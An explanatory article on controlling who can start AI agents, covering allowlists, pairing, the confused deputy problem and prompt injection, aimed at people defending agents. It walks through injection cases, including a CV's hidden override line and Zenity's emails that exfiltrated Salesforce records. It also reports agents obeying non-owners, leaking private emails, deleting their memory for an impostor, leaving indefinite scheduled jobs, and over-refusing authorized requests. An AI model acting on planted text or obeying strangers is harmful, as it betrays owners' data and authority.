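# Who can start an AI agent: trigger authorization as a safety control

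## What does it mean to control who can start an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email, running commands or editing files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. An agent sits idle until an event, called a trigger, starts it. The trigger might be a chat message, an incoming email, a new issue in a code repository, a timer or a call from another agent. Trigger authorization means deciding whose message or event may start the agent. A trigger gate enforces that decision with a check in ordinary code that runs before the model reads anything.

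Who can start an agent matters because an agent usually works with somebody's access. Its owner, the person who sets it up and controls it, connects it to a mailbox, a calendar or a company's code, and anyone who can start the agent gets some use of those connections. How much depends on the other main control, runtime limits, which restrict what an agent can do once it is running.

Chat is the simplest case. OpenClaw is software that connects a personal agent to apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. When the owner texts the agent to ask what is on tomorrow's calendar, the text starts a run, but other people can text the same number.

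Email agents often run without a request. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a guide to the company's agent-building tool Copilot Studio, gives the example of an agent that copies information from incoming emails into a database. Each incoming email triggers the agent, so the sender starts the run, perhaps without knowing the agent exists.

A software project keeps its files in a code repository, and outsiders propose changes to them through pull requests. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies which events start which automated steps. OpenAI's *codex-action* includes a sample workflow that runs Codex, the company's coding agent, whenever a user opens a pull request, and posts the agent's review as a comment. On a public project, the maintainers may not know the user whose pull request starts the agent.

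### Starting, seeing and doing

Whoever deploys one of these agents has to decide who may start a run, whose text the model sees during the run, and what the agent may do while it runs. These decisions have to be made separately as soon as a second person joins the chat. They are easy to mistake for a single decision in the simplest deployment, where one person sends the message, writes all the text and owns everything the agent can access.

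OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* distinguishes "trigger authorization", which is who can trigger the agent, from "context visibility", which is what extra material reaches the model along with a message, such as quoted text, thread history or the message someone is replying to. Suppose Ana may start the agent in a group chat but a stranger in the same chat may not. The stranger posts a message, and Ana replies to it, tags the agent and asks for a summary. The stranger's words reach the model even though the stranger didn't start the agent, because OpenClaw passes such context along as received by default. The owner can change this with a separate setting.

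If someone reports only that the model can see a stranger's text, OpenClaw's maintainers treat this as a hardening issue, not by itself a bypass of the access controls. That seems right, because the gate still kept the stranger from starting a run, which is all a gate does. OpenClaw's setting covers only text from the chat, but the same question arises for every web page, attachment and email the agent opens, and the term is useful for those too.

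The third decision is what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for Codex. A sandbox sets what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy sets when it must ask before acting. Neither layer concerns who started the run. The security checklist in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* covers all three decisions separately, advising maintainers to limit who can start the workflow, clean up text from pull requests and issues before the model reads it, and run the agent without administrator rights. A maintainer who does only one of these leaves the other two decisions to the defaults.

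### What a gate checks

A gate can check the sender's identity, check the sender's role, or require approval. An identity gate lets through only accounts or addresses on a list, called an allowlist. A role gate looks up the sender's standing on the platform. For example, OpenWrt, a project that makes an operating system for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that runs its agent only for comments by an owner, member or collaborator. An approval gate holds the run until an authorized person agrees to it.

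The OpenWrt workflow also requires the comment to contain the phrase "/claude". This is a convenience that keeps the agent from answering every comment, but anyone can type the phrase. OpenClaw counts "mention gates", which make an agent respond in a group only when someone addresses it, as part of trigger authorization. In a group of strangers, a mention gate alone lets anyone start the agent.

Identity and role gates also depend on knowing who the sender is. Suppose a message from Ana's account asks an agent to publish a new version of some software. Authentication checks whether the sender is really Ana, and authorization checks whether Ana may start this task. If a thief has Ana's phone, the gate admits the thief even though the allowlist is correct. If Ana left the company in March but is still on the allowlist, the gate admits her when it shouldn't. Better logins would help with the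 stolen phone but not with the outdated allowlist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two terms because each has its own kind of failure, and it treats authentication as necessary but not sufficient.

Even a correct yes from the gate covers less than it seems to. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an authenticated employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission to open the personnel database. The agent does have permission, because it needs the database for administrative work. Write R for the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. The trouble arises whenever

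(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

If the agent runs the query, the employee gets to use authority they don't have themselves. The gate that let them start the agent identified them correctly, and they may well have been allowed to use the agent for other things.

### The confused deputy

This is an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named it after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because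 it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, with no way to specify which to use for each file. He could not blame the code that wrote the output, because it had been correct when it was written. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Users who have no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, so they cannot direct it to write there.

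A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority induces to use that authority on their behalf. An open trigger, one that anyone can set off, creates this situation directly. R has no pair (stranger, target) for any of the owner's private resources, but it does have pairs for the agent, because the owner granted them to make the agent useful. The condition in the salary case therefore holds for every private resource the agent can reach, and a stranger only has to send a message to exploit it.

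An agent can act with considerable authority once someone starts it. Anthropic asks maintainers who install its repository agent to grant it read and write access to files, issues and pull requests. In Copilot Studio, event triggers can use only the credentials of the person who built the agent, so Microsoft warns that other users might obtain information or prompt actions with the builder's authority. Administrators can forbid event triggers altogether, and Microsoft's *Data policy example* gives preventing data theft as one reason to do so.

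A gate does not solve the confused deputy problem. The user in Hardy's story was allowed to run the compiler, so a check on who could start it would not have stopped them. A gate reduces the number of people who can misuse an agent's authority, but it doesn't limit what the remaining people can get the agent to do or protect against text that reaches the model from someone else.

### Prompt injection

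That text is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in untrusted material instead of those its user intended. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the injection as indirect when the attacker never interacts with the model directly and leaves the instruction in something the agent will retrieve. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrated prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as a command.

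Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by rewriting it to keep the two authorities separate, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". Unlike a database engine, which can keep commands and data in separate channels, a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary between what its developer asked for and what a stranger wrote. On this view, developers can make injection rarer and less damaging but should not count on eliminating it.

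They have certainly made it rarer. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which success rates ran from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest set a demanding standard, counting an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The same page cites published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defense. Price matters as well. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the planted instruction was presented as a necessary step in the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the forbidden action 19% of the time on average, and twelve cheaper ones 60% of the time. The attempts took place in a sandbox, so these rates measure how persuadable the models were, not how much damage followed.

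### One request from three places

Suppose an agent can read its owner's files and send email, and only the owner's account can start it. A request comes in to forward last week's invoices to a certain address.

The owner sends it as a chat message. The account is on the allowlist, so the gate lets the run start, and the invoices go out as the owner wanted.

If a stranger sends the same words from another account, the gate finds no match and drops the message before it reaches a model, so the model's quality makes no difference. According to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, a stranger's message "never reaches the model" under OpenClaw's default settings on most channels. If the trigger had been open, the model would have received a plain request for the owner's invoices, and the outcome would have depended on its judgment and on any runtime limits.

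Now the owner asks the agent to summarize a document from a new supplier. On page nine, the stranger has written that, to complete the summary, the agent must forward last week's invoices to the stranger's address. The gate checks that the chat message came from the owner's account and starts the run before the model opens the document.

| Who wrote the request for the invoices | Who started the run | What the gate does |
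|---|---|---|
| The owner, in a chat message | The owner | Starts the run |
| A stranger, in a chat message | The stranger | Drops the message |
| A stranger, inside a document the owner asked the agent to read | The owner | Starts the run |

A gate uses only the middle column, which shows who started the run. It can distinguish the owner's message from the stranger's message, but not from the stranger's text in the document, because the owner started both of those runs. Tightening the allowlist does not help, since it already contains only one person. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

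Later identity checks may also miss the planted request. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential, which authenticates the caller, but it cannot determine that an outsider's email prompted the call. Catching the planted request requires a control on the run itself. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent reading the supplier's document could no longer send the owner's invoices anywhere.

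Attackers have reason to study triggers in either situation. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has included the discovery of an agent's activation triggers since September 2025. That entry, *Activation Triggers*, covers keywords, incoming emails, newly added documents and other events that start an agent, and notes that an adversary could try to trigger the agent from outside its environment. A gate can stop an outside attempt of this kind, such as the stranger's chat message. A related entry, *Triggered*, covers malicious text that may already be somewhere in the victim's environment until a user's action or another event sets it off. An attacker using this technique doesn't need to get past the gate and only has to learn what the owner is likely to ask the agent to read.

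## How do chat agents decide whose messages to act on?

Either a trigger gate, which is ordinary code, or the model can decide whose messages a chat agent acts on. Without a gate, every message starts a run, and the model decides whether to carry out the sender's request based on the text and anything else it can see about the sender.

The chat platform attaches an account number to each message, and the sender can't edit it. The code checks that number, while the model relies on the message's text, where the sender can claim anything.

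### A stranger's message in OpenClaw

Suppose a stranger finds the Telegram account of someone's OpenClaw agent and writes, "Send me this week's calendar." Telegram delivers the message with the stranger's numeric account ID. Before processing the message, OpenClaw applies the direct-message policy that the owner has chosen from four options.

| Policy | What happens to a direct message from an unknown account |
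|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | OpenClaw replies with a code and ignores the account until the owner approves it |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks the message and sends no code |
| Open | The message starts a run |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores the message, as it does every direct message |

Under pairing, a stranger who messages the agent receives a code and can't get to the owner's calendar. The code gives no access until the owner enters it in OpenClaw's command line. A friend who wants access can read the code to the owner over the phone, so the owner knows which account is the friend's. An owner who approves a pending request without asking anyone about it can't be sure whose account it is.

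The code expires after an hour. Sending more messages doesn't produce another code until there is a new request, and OpenClaw holds at most three pending requests for each channel (connected app). These limits keep strangers from flooding the owner with requests. A small drawback of the cap is that three strangers could presumably fill the queue and keep a genuine newcomer waiting.

The first approval needs more care than later ones. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*, if the agent has no command owner yet, the first account to complete pairing becomes one. That account can then use owner-only commands and approve commands the agent wants to run on its computer. If the person setting up the agent pairs a friend's account before their own, the friend gets those powers.

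For an agent with a single owner, OpenClaw recommends the allowlist policy over pairing, with the owner's numeric Telegram ID on the list. Usernames are poor entries because someone else can take a username after its owner changes it. OpenClaw's setup now asks only for numeric IDs, and a repair command tries to convert usernames in older lists to numeric IDs.

To open the agent to everyone, an owner must both set the policy to open and add an asterisk to the allowlist, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. Anyone on Telegram who finds or guesses the agent's username can then command it. OpenClaw reserves this policy for intentionally public agents with tightly restricted tools. The asterisk also lets everyone use the agent's slash commands, which are typed controls for the agent itself, unless the owner keeps a separate list for those.

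This kind of check gives the same result every time, however persuasive the message is. But it can also block the owner when they write from somebody else's account.

### Groups and mentions

Suppose the stranger is a new colleague, and the owner approves the pairing request. If the colleague later writes to the agent in a group chat, the approval doesn't apply there, because pairing grants access only to direct messages.

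When a message arrives in a Telegram group, OpenClaw checks first whether the owner has allowed the group, then whether the sender may start the agent there, and then whether the message addresses the agent. By default, the owner must list a group before any message from it can pass. If the owner hasn't made a separate list of group senders, OpenClaw uses the allowlist in its configuration but ignores accounts approved through pairing. Unless the allowlist code has a bug, the colleague's message stops at the sender check.

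Tagging the agent would not help the colleague, because anyone in the group can do that. OpenClaw treats a reply to one of the agent's messages as an implicit mention, but replying doesn't get an unlisted sender past the sender check either.

A message can reach the model even if it doesn't mention the agent. When the owner requires mentions, OpenClaw records messages without one from permitted senders but doesn't start a run. The next run can then include recent group history as context, up to 50 messages by default.

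Some owners don't need an allowlist of group senders. OpenClaw considers it normal for any member of a private room of family, friends or teammates to be able to start the agent. Whoever can add people to the room then decides who can start the agent, so the owner has to trust that person's invitations as well as the current members. For rooms that strangers can join, OpenClaw advises keeping "sender allowlists or mention gating". Mention gating alone seems too weak for these rooms, because a mention proves so little.

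Besides admitting or rejecting a sender, OpenClaw's code can choose the agent's tools according to who sent the message. An owner might deny the file-writing and editing tools to everyone who sends a direct message, then lift the restriction for one account. A ban in the agent's global settings would still apply to that account, because a denial in any layer of the settings blocks the tool. This limit applies at runtime and relies on the gate to identify the sender. It lets an owner admit a colleague without letting the colleague do everything the owner can.

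### Several people in one session

Even when a gate admits only the right people, sharing a session can cause problems between them. A session is the running conversation that the model receives as context. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages from every app into one session, so that an owner can begin a task on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram.

Suppose the owner adds a housemate to the allowlist. On Monday the owner asks the agent to book a medical appointment. On Tuesday the housemate asks what the agent has been working on. The appointment is in the session, so only the model's judgment keeps it out of the reply. The gate correctly let both messages through, because both people had permission to start the agent.

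The owner can fix part of this by giving each sender a separate session, a setting OpenClaw's security audit recommends when it detects several people sending direct messages. OpenClaw describes the setting as separating only message context. The housemates still share one agent on one machine. For people who might act against each other, OpenClaw advises running separate gateways, the server processes that connect an agent to its apps.

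Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoSec*, tested what can leak between communities when an agent has a separate session for each one but uses the same private memory and file workspace for all of them. They ran complete agent systems, including OpenClaw, in simulated communities, with each agent representing one user. An agent might, for instance, belong to both a health support group and a workplace group.

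Each of the 208 scenarios included an attempt to extract protected information. Some attackers falsely claimed permission or impersonated someone. Others planted instructions in documents, put false permissions in the agent's memory, or combined steps that looked harmless individually. OpenClaw disclosed protected information in 29% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% with Qwen 3.8 Max. It completed the legitimate task about 96% of the time with either model, so an owner who checked only whether tasks were completed would have noticed little wrong.

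These rates were measured under attack, and an ordinary household would see fewer leaks. They still show that separate sessions offer limited protection once someone in a group wants another person's information. In 96 of the scenarios, someone's membership, role or relationship to another group changed before the test, and Chen and colleagues list failed revocation among the recurring problems. Revocation is easier in a gate. When an owner removes an account from OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist, the change applies from that account's next message, although a run that has already started keeps its old settings.

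### Leaving the decision to the model

In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues show what can happen when people other than its owner can reach an agent and the model has to decide whom to obey. They set up OpenClaw agents on Discord, a group-chat platform, and gave them email accounts. Four agents, including Ash, Flux and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

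Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine. It could use the command line and its tools without restriction, and it could edit its own operating instructions. Those instructions named the owner, but other researchers could also message the agent.

The agents obeyed most requests from non-owners. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files and ran commands for a researcher who had no authority over either agent, even when a request had no evident purpose and did nothing for the owner. They refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious.

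A researcher got much more information from Ash by applying pressure. They accused the agent of violating privacy, said that time was running out, and asked for a file listing every email since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the messages, Ash also supplied nine unrelated emails.

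Jarvis refused one direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. The researcher then asked for the whole email, and Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included. The refusal seems to have depended on how sensitive the request sounded rather than who was asking, since the same researcher got the number by rewording the request.

Non-owners could also commit the agents to open-ended work. One told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure model use. The tokens cost little, but Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. This is more worrying because a single instruction from a non-owner left a permanent process on the owner's server.

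In the clearest identity failure, a researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name, began to shut itself down on request, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and reassigned administrative access.

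The user ID would have exposed the impostor in both channels, but Ash checked it in only one. In the other, Ash relied on the name and the tone of the conversation. An allowlist containing only the owner's ID would have checked the user ID every time, blocking the impostor and the other non-owners' Discord requests. It would also have prevented much of the study, which needed non-owners to talk to the agents.

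### What the agents resisted

The agents did refuse some attacks. One researcher tried fake system commands and administrator tags in more than 14 variations, along with encoded instructions and instructions inside an image. The agent followed none of them, replying once that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". An agent also refused to forge an email's sender address, even when told it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed the bank account number, refused to change it in the stored email when a researcher claimed it was wrong.

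Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but their method was weak because they asked for confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the email said had been taken over. If the story had been true, the impostor would have been the one answering. A check in code would also trust a stolen account, so the model's judgment added little protection here.

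In another test, the agents' judgment did help. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When the agents later shared summaries of their work, Doug pointed out that the researcher had begun with ordinary conversation and then moved on to directory listings and file transfers, and Mira said it would stop complying. An allowlist can't detect this kind of pattern in requests from someone it has admitted. But the two agents ran on the same model and first gave opposite answers to the same request, which would be a serious defect in an authorization check.

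Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They kept no complete count of requests or failed attacks, so "most" can't be turned into a percentage. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one found the private-channel method. The agents' unrestricted tools also made each mistake more damaging than it would be for an agent that could only, say, read a calendar. The email disclosures, the long loop and the successful impersonation all involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not run a matching set of tests on the Claude agents, so the results can't be used to rank the two models.

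### Do newer models tell owners from strangers?

Shapira and colleagues argue that agents cannot reliably tell people's roles apart, so they "default to satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". A better model might be harder to pressure, but it would still need to know who was speaking.

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related systems and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. OpenClaw checked whether the sender was the owner, but used the result only to block owner-only tools. This was deliberate, since OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted operator. Ash, however, had been able to see Discord user IDs, so the information the model receives apparently varies with the version or the app.

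Siu and colleagues then gave ten models the missing information. Their test has 135 pairs of scenarios, and each pair contains the same request, authorized in one scenario and unauthorized in the other. To pass a pair, a model must carry out the authorized request and decline the unauthorized one, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

Without any information about authorization, the two halves look identical to the model. If it acts on a request with probability q, and the two runs are independent, it passes the pair with probability

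q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4.

The models passed 5.8% of pairs in this condition, and in 55% of pairs they carried out both requests. The pass rate is a poor measure of their judgment, because they had nothing to base a judgment on. A model behind the software that Siu and colleagues audited is in the same position.

The researchers next put the session's permissions into the prompt and labeled each document with its author and whether the software had verified that author. The pass rate rose to 49%. Models declined 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%, but completed only 63% of authorized ones, up from 61%. In 22% of 500 sampled failures on authorized requests, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the requester had permission to use it.

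Models erred in different directions. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but declined only 32% of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three others declined at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed 33% to 61% of authorized ones. An owner would find an agent dangerous if it accepted as many unauthorized requests as Grok 4.20 did, and might soon stop using one that completed so few authorized ones.

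Siu and colleagues conclude that authorization checks belong in code. This is convincing when the check is whether a known user may take a certain action, since software can look that up without relying on the model. Checks are harder to write when the answer depends on whose text prompted the action, because the software then has to track the text's origin through the run. Even with every unauthorized action blocked, the researchers calculated a pass rate of only 63%, because a check cannot make a model carry out an authorized request that it has declined.

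Those tests took place in April and May 2026. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models, including newer ones. In one task, a model guards a resource such as a salary database while simulated users with stated roles ask for information, some of whom falsely claim to be authorized. The model receives two scores out of 100, one for privacy and one for usefulness to authorized users.

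GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy and 60.4 for usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness, so a model can do well on one without giving up as much of the other as the rest did. For controlling access to salaries, a model that protects privacy less well under repeated questions is a poor substitute for a database permission, which doesn't change with repeated requests.

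The models in these tests could trust what they read about each user's identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) describes a small experiment in which all five models rejected a user's unsupported claim to be one of their developers. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test that would establish whether the claim was true.

Claude declined to set a test to check whether a user was a developer. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the researchers had prepared the answers from public technical information. This gave the user no extra access, but it could become dangerous in an agent that saved the result to memory and consulted it later. Abbas and Xu argue that an agent's record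 of someone's identity must come from outside the model.

Even the distinction between the user's messages and other text is unreliable inside a model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that injected text passed as the user's own more than 95% of the time in tests of several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4.

Newer models are better at refusing people when the software gives them the sender's identity and permissions. Even with these results, the model is not a good place to establish identity. Its judgment is more useful to an owner after a gate has checked identity, when someone the gate admitted makes a strange request.

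### Sharing, login and the maker's credentials

Workplace agents can identify users more easily, because an employer usually has a login system that covers everyone. In Copilot Studio, the employee who builds an agent, called the maker, can require users to sign in and can choose whom to share the agent with. The login authenticates a user, and the sharing setting authorizes them to start the agent.

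Microsoft's February 2026 list of ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio begins with mistakes in these settings. The first is sharing an agent with the whole organization or with broad groups. Employees who don't understand the agent's purpose may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and an attacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account can use the agent as an entry point. The people who build agents share them this widely because it is quick and easy.

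Some agents require no login, so anyone with the link can use them, including people outside the company. A maker may have turned the login off for testing and forgotten about it, or thought it was optional. Without a login, the agent also can't apply an allowlist, because it has no user identity to compare with the list.

Microsoft illustrates the problem with a help-desk agent. A support team member connects it to an internal database to improve its answers, then decides it doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it. Microsoft finds more than half of the ten risks on its list in this agent. It says such agents are surprisingly common but gives no counts. It also sells the security product that the list recommends for finding them.

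How much harm either mistake can do depends on whose credentials the agent uses, the sixth setting on the list. Suppose a payroll manager built the agent that the employee asked for everyone's salaries, and connected it to the personnel database. If the agent uses the employee's credentials, the database refuses the request. If it uses the payroll manager's, the database returns the salaries, and only the model's judgment or some other limit on the run can keep them from the employee.

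The difference is easy to write down. Let R(p) be the set of resources connected to the agent that party p may open. A user u of an agent that runs on the credentials of its maker m gains possible access to

R(m) \ R(u),

which is everything the maker may open and the user may not. If the agent runs on the user's own credentials, this extra access is empty.

Broad sharing therefore does limited damage when the agent runs with each user's own permissions. A new user may still misuse an action they are allowed to take, or trigger one by accident, but the agent doesn't give them access to any new files. If it runs with the maker's credentials, each additional user could reach everything the maker can reach through the agent. Users with the least access of their own gain the most, and they also have the least reason to use a payroll manager's permissions.

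Removing the login is even worse. An anonymous visitor has no permissions inside the company, so R(u) is empty and the extra access is all of R(m). The agent can't use the visitor's credentials either, because it doesn't know who the visitor is, so any private data it can reach must come through credentials that someone else supplied.

This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the maker's authority in place of the compiler's. Makers often cause it by accident when they test the agent with their own account, find that it works, and publish it without changing the setting. Colleagues may not notice the problem, since an agent with too much access answers their questions at least as well as one with the right amount.

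Copilot Studio's defaults guard against some of this. The recommended settings require a company login, and a maker who removes it sees a warning while building the agent and another when publishing it. Microsoft says tools use the end user's credentials by default and that switching to the maker's triggers a warning. But in the same document, Microsoft says the maker's credentials are the default for certain tools, so a maker should check each tool separately.

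A warning leaves the decision with the maker, and the maker in the help-desk example had already decided that a login was unnecessary. But administrators can block all agents in the company that don't require a login, limit how many people a maker can share an agent with, and restrict the use of makers' credentials. They also need to look for agents that are no longer used, because a published agent can still respond to requests long after its maker has forgotten about it.

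For a chat agent, the most useful of these measures is probably to run it on each user's own credentials, which limits the damage even if the maker has shared the agent too widely. In Copilot Studio, this isn't possible for agents that start on incoming email, because event triggers always run on the maker's credentials.

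## Can an email agent be gated when anyone can write to it?

The maker of an email agent in Copilot Studio can gate it by listing the addresses allowed to start it. This works when the maker knows the right senders in advance, such as a company's regular suppliers, but it works badly for an address meant to receive mail from strangers. In many email agents, the sender doesn't start the run, so a list of allowed senders can't control it.

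### Who starts the run

Suppose a stranger emails someone whose agent can read the mailbox. The owner may have set up the agent in any of three ways.

If every incoming email starts a run, a stranger can start the agent by sending one. In August, *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could set up email-triggered tasks for Gmail. With a sender allowlist, a stranger's email would still reach the mailbox but would not start a run.

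The agent may instead read the inbox on a timer. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* shows a task that checks Gmail every hour for news of delivered packages. The owner starts these runs by setting the timer, but the agent still reads a stranger's email on the next run. Switching from an event trigger to a timer therefore delays an attack but doesn't prevent it. The switch could even make an attack slightly worse, because the model may read the hostile email in the same batch as private ones.

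The owner may also ask the agent a question about the inbox. If the agent searches the emails for an answer and finds a stranger's email, that email reaches the model.

| Design | Who starts the run | What a sender allowlist would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each incoming email starts a run | The sender | Every run by an unlisted sender |
| The agent reads the inbox on a timer | The owner, by setting the timer | No runs |
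| The user asks about the inbox | The user | No runs |

When a timer or a user's question starts the agent, the software can still check senders against a list as it selects emails for the model to read. This controls context visibility, but the owner misses some mail because the agent can't report emails from unlisted senders.

### What a sender check can rely on

A gate on Telegram can check the account number that Telegram attaches to each message. No single company does this for email, because anyone can run a mail server. The sender's software fills in the visible From line and can put any name and address there. A gate that compared only this line with an allowlist would admit anyone who entered the owner's address.

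Three checks on the domain, the part of an address after the @, make forgery harder. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message, and the receiver verifies the signature with a key the domain's owner has published. Either check can pass for a domain other than the one in the From line, because SPF checks the return address for bounced mail, which most readers never see, and a DKIM signature can name any domain the signer controls.

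DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) adds the missing comparison. Write F for the domain in the From line, S for the domain that SPF checked and D for the domain in the DKIM signature. A message passes DMARC if

(SPF passes and S matches F) or (DKIM passes and D matches F).

The domain's owner also publishes a policy, in which they ask receivers to reject messages that fail DMARC, treat them as suspicious or take no action. Many owners ask for no action, so a forged message can still reach the inbox. A gate should therefore check that a message passes DMARC and that its address is on the list.

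Even then, passing the checks shows only that a message came through the domain's mail system. If a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, the thief's email passes every check and matches the allowlist.

Forwarding causes two problems. When Ana, who is on the allowlist, forwards a stranger's email to the agent, the checks correctly identify her as the sender, but the stranger's text reaches the model inside her message. Automatic forwarding can also make genuine mail fail the checks, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's SPF list and a mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks the DKIM signature. A strict gate may then drop a message from someone it should admit.

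A lookalike domain, such as one with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can pass all three checks because the attacker owns it. An allowlist of exact addresses still blocks it because the code compares characters. Lookalikes get through looser rules, such as a match on the sender's display name, and they can fool people. An employee updating the allowlist may add the wrong address because it looks right.

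ChatGPT's Gmail triggers can filter messages by sender or subject. A subject filter prevents unnecessary runs, but like OpenWrt's "/claude" phrase, it doesn't check identity, because the sender writes the subject.

### Zenity's customer-service agent

In 2025 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built and tested an agent that had no sender check. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the agent, a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had presented in a video in October 2024. Every new email to a shared inbox started a run. With no person involved, the agent looked up the customer in Salesforce, a customer database, checked a file to see which representative handled the account, and emailed the request to that representative.

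In *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (2025), Sharbat describes playing an outsider who had found the inbox's address. Sharbat's emails were disguised as corrections to the agent's instructions and told it to send its answer to an outside address. One email obtained the names of the agent's knowledge sources, and another obtained a list of its tools. Sharbat used that information to write an email that obtained the whole file of representatives. The next email obtained dozens of Salesforce customer records, as many as would fit in one message.

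The agent already had permission to search Salesforce and send email, just as Ash already had access to the email records it gave a non-owner. The outsider didn't need a password, and nobody at the company had to click anything. The file in the replica held only about ten rows, although Sharbat estimates that such an agent could leak about a hundred at a time. Zenity attacked its own copy, so the test doesn't show what McKinsey's agent would have disclosed, but Sharbat says McKinsey had also let any email trigger its agent.

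Zenity reported the problem on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on April 24 and paid Zenity $8,000. The test emails then stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Sharbat's testing suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognize and filter out injection attempts. Sharbat expects reworded attacks to get through. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, Office 365 IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. It agrees that the fix covers only the attack as described.

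Sharbat advises anyone whose agent monitors an inbox to define the exact addresses that can trigger it. In the replica, this would have stopped all the outsider's emails before the model read them, whereas a classifier has to recognize each new wording.

### An inbox for strangers

This agent's inbox was open so that customers could send requests, and the company can't list people who haven't written to it yet.

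The company could still make a partial list of allowed senders. The agent's job was to match a request to an existing account, and a customer database normally holds contact addresses. The company could let those addresses start the agent and send all other emails to an employee. The employee would have received the email from Zenity's outsider, along with emails from new customers, colleagues of existing contacts, and customers writing from personal addresses. If most requests come from known contacts, the agent would still handle most requests.

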